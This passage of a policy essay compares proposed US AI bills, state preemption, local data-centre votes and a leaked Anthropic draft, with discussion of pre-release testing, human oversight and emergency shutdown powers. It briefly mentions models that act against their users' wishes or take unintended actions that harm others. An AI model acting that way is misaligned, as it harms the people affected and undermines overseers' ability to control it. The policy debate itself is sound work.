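FRONTIER is the least likely of the three to go too far. An earlier version matched the burden to the developer's size, according to FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. Every frontier developer would have had to publish reports on its models. A large developer would also have needed an outsider to certify that it followed its own safety plan, and only a very large one would have needed a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety practices were good enough. This puts the expensive checks on the developers that probably have the most dangerous models. The bill could still do too little, because a regulator without binding standards has less to enforce.

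MONITOR addresses the risk that a company releases a model that criminals or terrorists could use, or that acts against its users' wishes. Its downside depends on how long approval takes. If approval takes 30 days and developers keep working in the meantime, the public would get each model a month late, but the lag wouldn't grow from one model to the next. By Barnett's arithmetic, a month's delay has to remove about 0.06 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile, and a year's delay twelve times as much. Whether the bill goes too far could therefore depend on whether there are enough testers to approve models quickly, so it would be sensible for legislators to fund the testers before they require approval.

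The SAFE AI Act addresses more of the danger. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, so they might catch problems like those that led to the July break-in. The regulator could also limit how fast a model's abilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Delays of this kind add up, because companies have to wait before they can use each model to help build the next. But the draft doesn't specify how fast abilities may grow, so nobody can yet say whether the limit would be too strict.

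Developers would also be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. Liability has an advantage over a fixed requirement because it costs a careful company little and lets the people who know the system best choose the precautions. It suits an accident like the one at Hugging Face, where there was a victim to compensate. It would work badly for a catastrophe, since a bankrupt company can't pay for millions of deaths.

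The timetable is the draft's worst feature. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Hashim and colleagues object that this is far too long to wait, given how fast AI is advancing. The delay also creates a risk of overregulation, because the government could halt a model before it had written the standards for when to do so, which is close to what happened to Fable.

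None of the three would override stronger state laws. A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had demanded this in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted Congress to set binding minimum standards that states could exceed and to require independent audits. It argued that voluntary promises go only as far as companies choose.

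Londono would have Congress do the opposite. His objection to the patchwork would be much stronger if states had strict laws rather than today's disclosure rules, and strict laws may be coming. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, compulsory outside oversight, a cap on AI systems that improve themselves, and emergency power for the state to shut down AI. If MONITOR also became law, the federal government could approve a model that California then shut down. A state cap might also make nobody safer, because a company could respond by moving its research to Texas.

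The states' power to regulate AI is still useful while Congress has passed nothing. As a compromise, federal law could override state law only on subjects where it sets a binding standard. This would remove duplicate testing rules without leaving subjects unregulated because Congress had failed to act.

### The votes against data centres

In November 2026, voters in some American communities backed local measures to restrict data centres. Opponents of the centres often complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

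These are ordinary local complaints, and a town may be right to refuse a data centre that is noisy and raises its electricity bills. Its residents can weigh those harms against the tax revenue and jobs it would bring. But the measures offer almost no protection against an AI catastrophe. A developer that can't build in one county will usually try another. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer for everyone, including hospitals and safety researchers, but a company could still use what it had for its riskiest experiments.

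The Institute for Progress had expected public pressure to produce something this crude if the government had no better plan. The votes don't prove that prediction right, because people worried about their water supply would have opposed the buildings whatever the federal government did about superintelligence. Whether any one measure went too far depends on its costs and benefits for that town. As AI safety policy, the measures are aimed at the wrong target.

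### Why the companies' own proposals need checking

Several people who say regulation has gone wrong want Congress to replace improvised orders with a clear law, rather than increase or reduce regulation. After the Fable episode, Anthropic called for strong rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, and OpenAI wanted a repeatable process for future releases.

In October, however, *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim concluded that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its stated concern for safety, and feared that passing a weak law would prevent a stronger one.

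Part of that result may be hard to avoid, because any fair procedure limits an official's freedom to act. If the commerce secretary had needed to publish evidence and hear Anthropic's reply before the June order, Fable would probably have stayed online. The same requirement could also delay a shutdown by days when a model really was helping someone attack a power grid. A law could allow for both cases by letting the secretary halt a model immediately for perhaps 72 hours, then requiring published evidence and an independent technical review to keep it offline longer. Under that rule, Fable might have been back online by 15 June.
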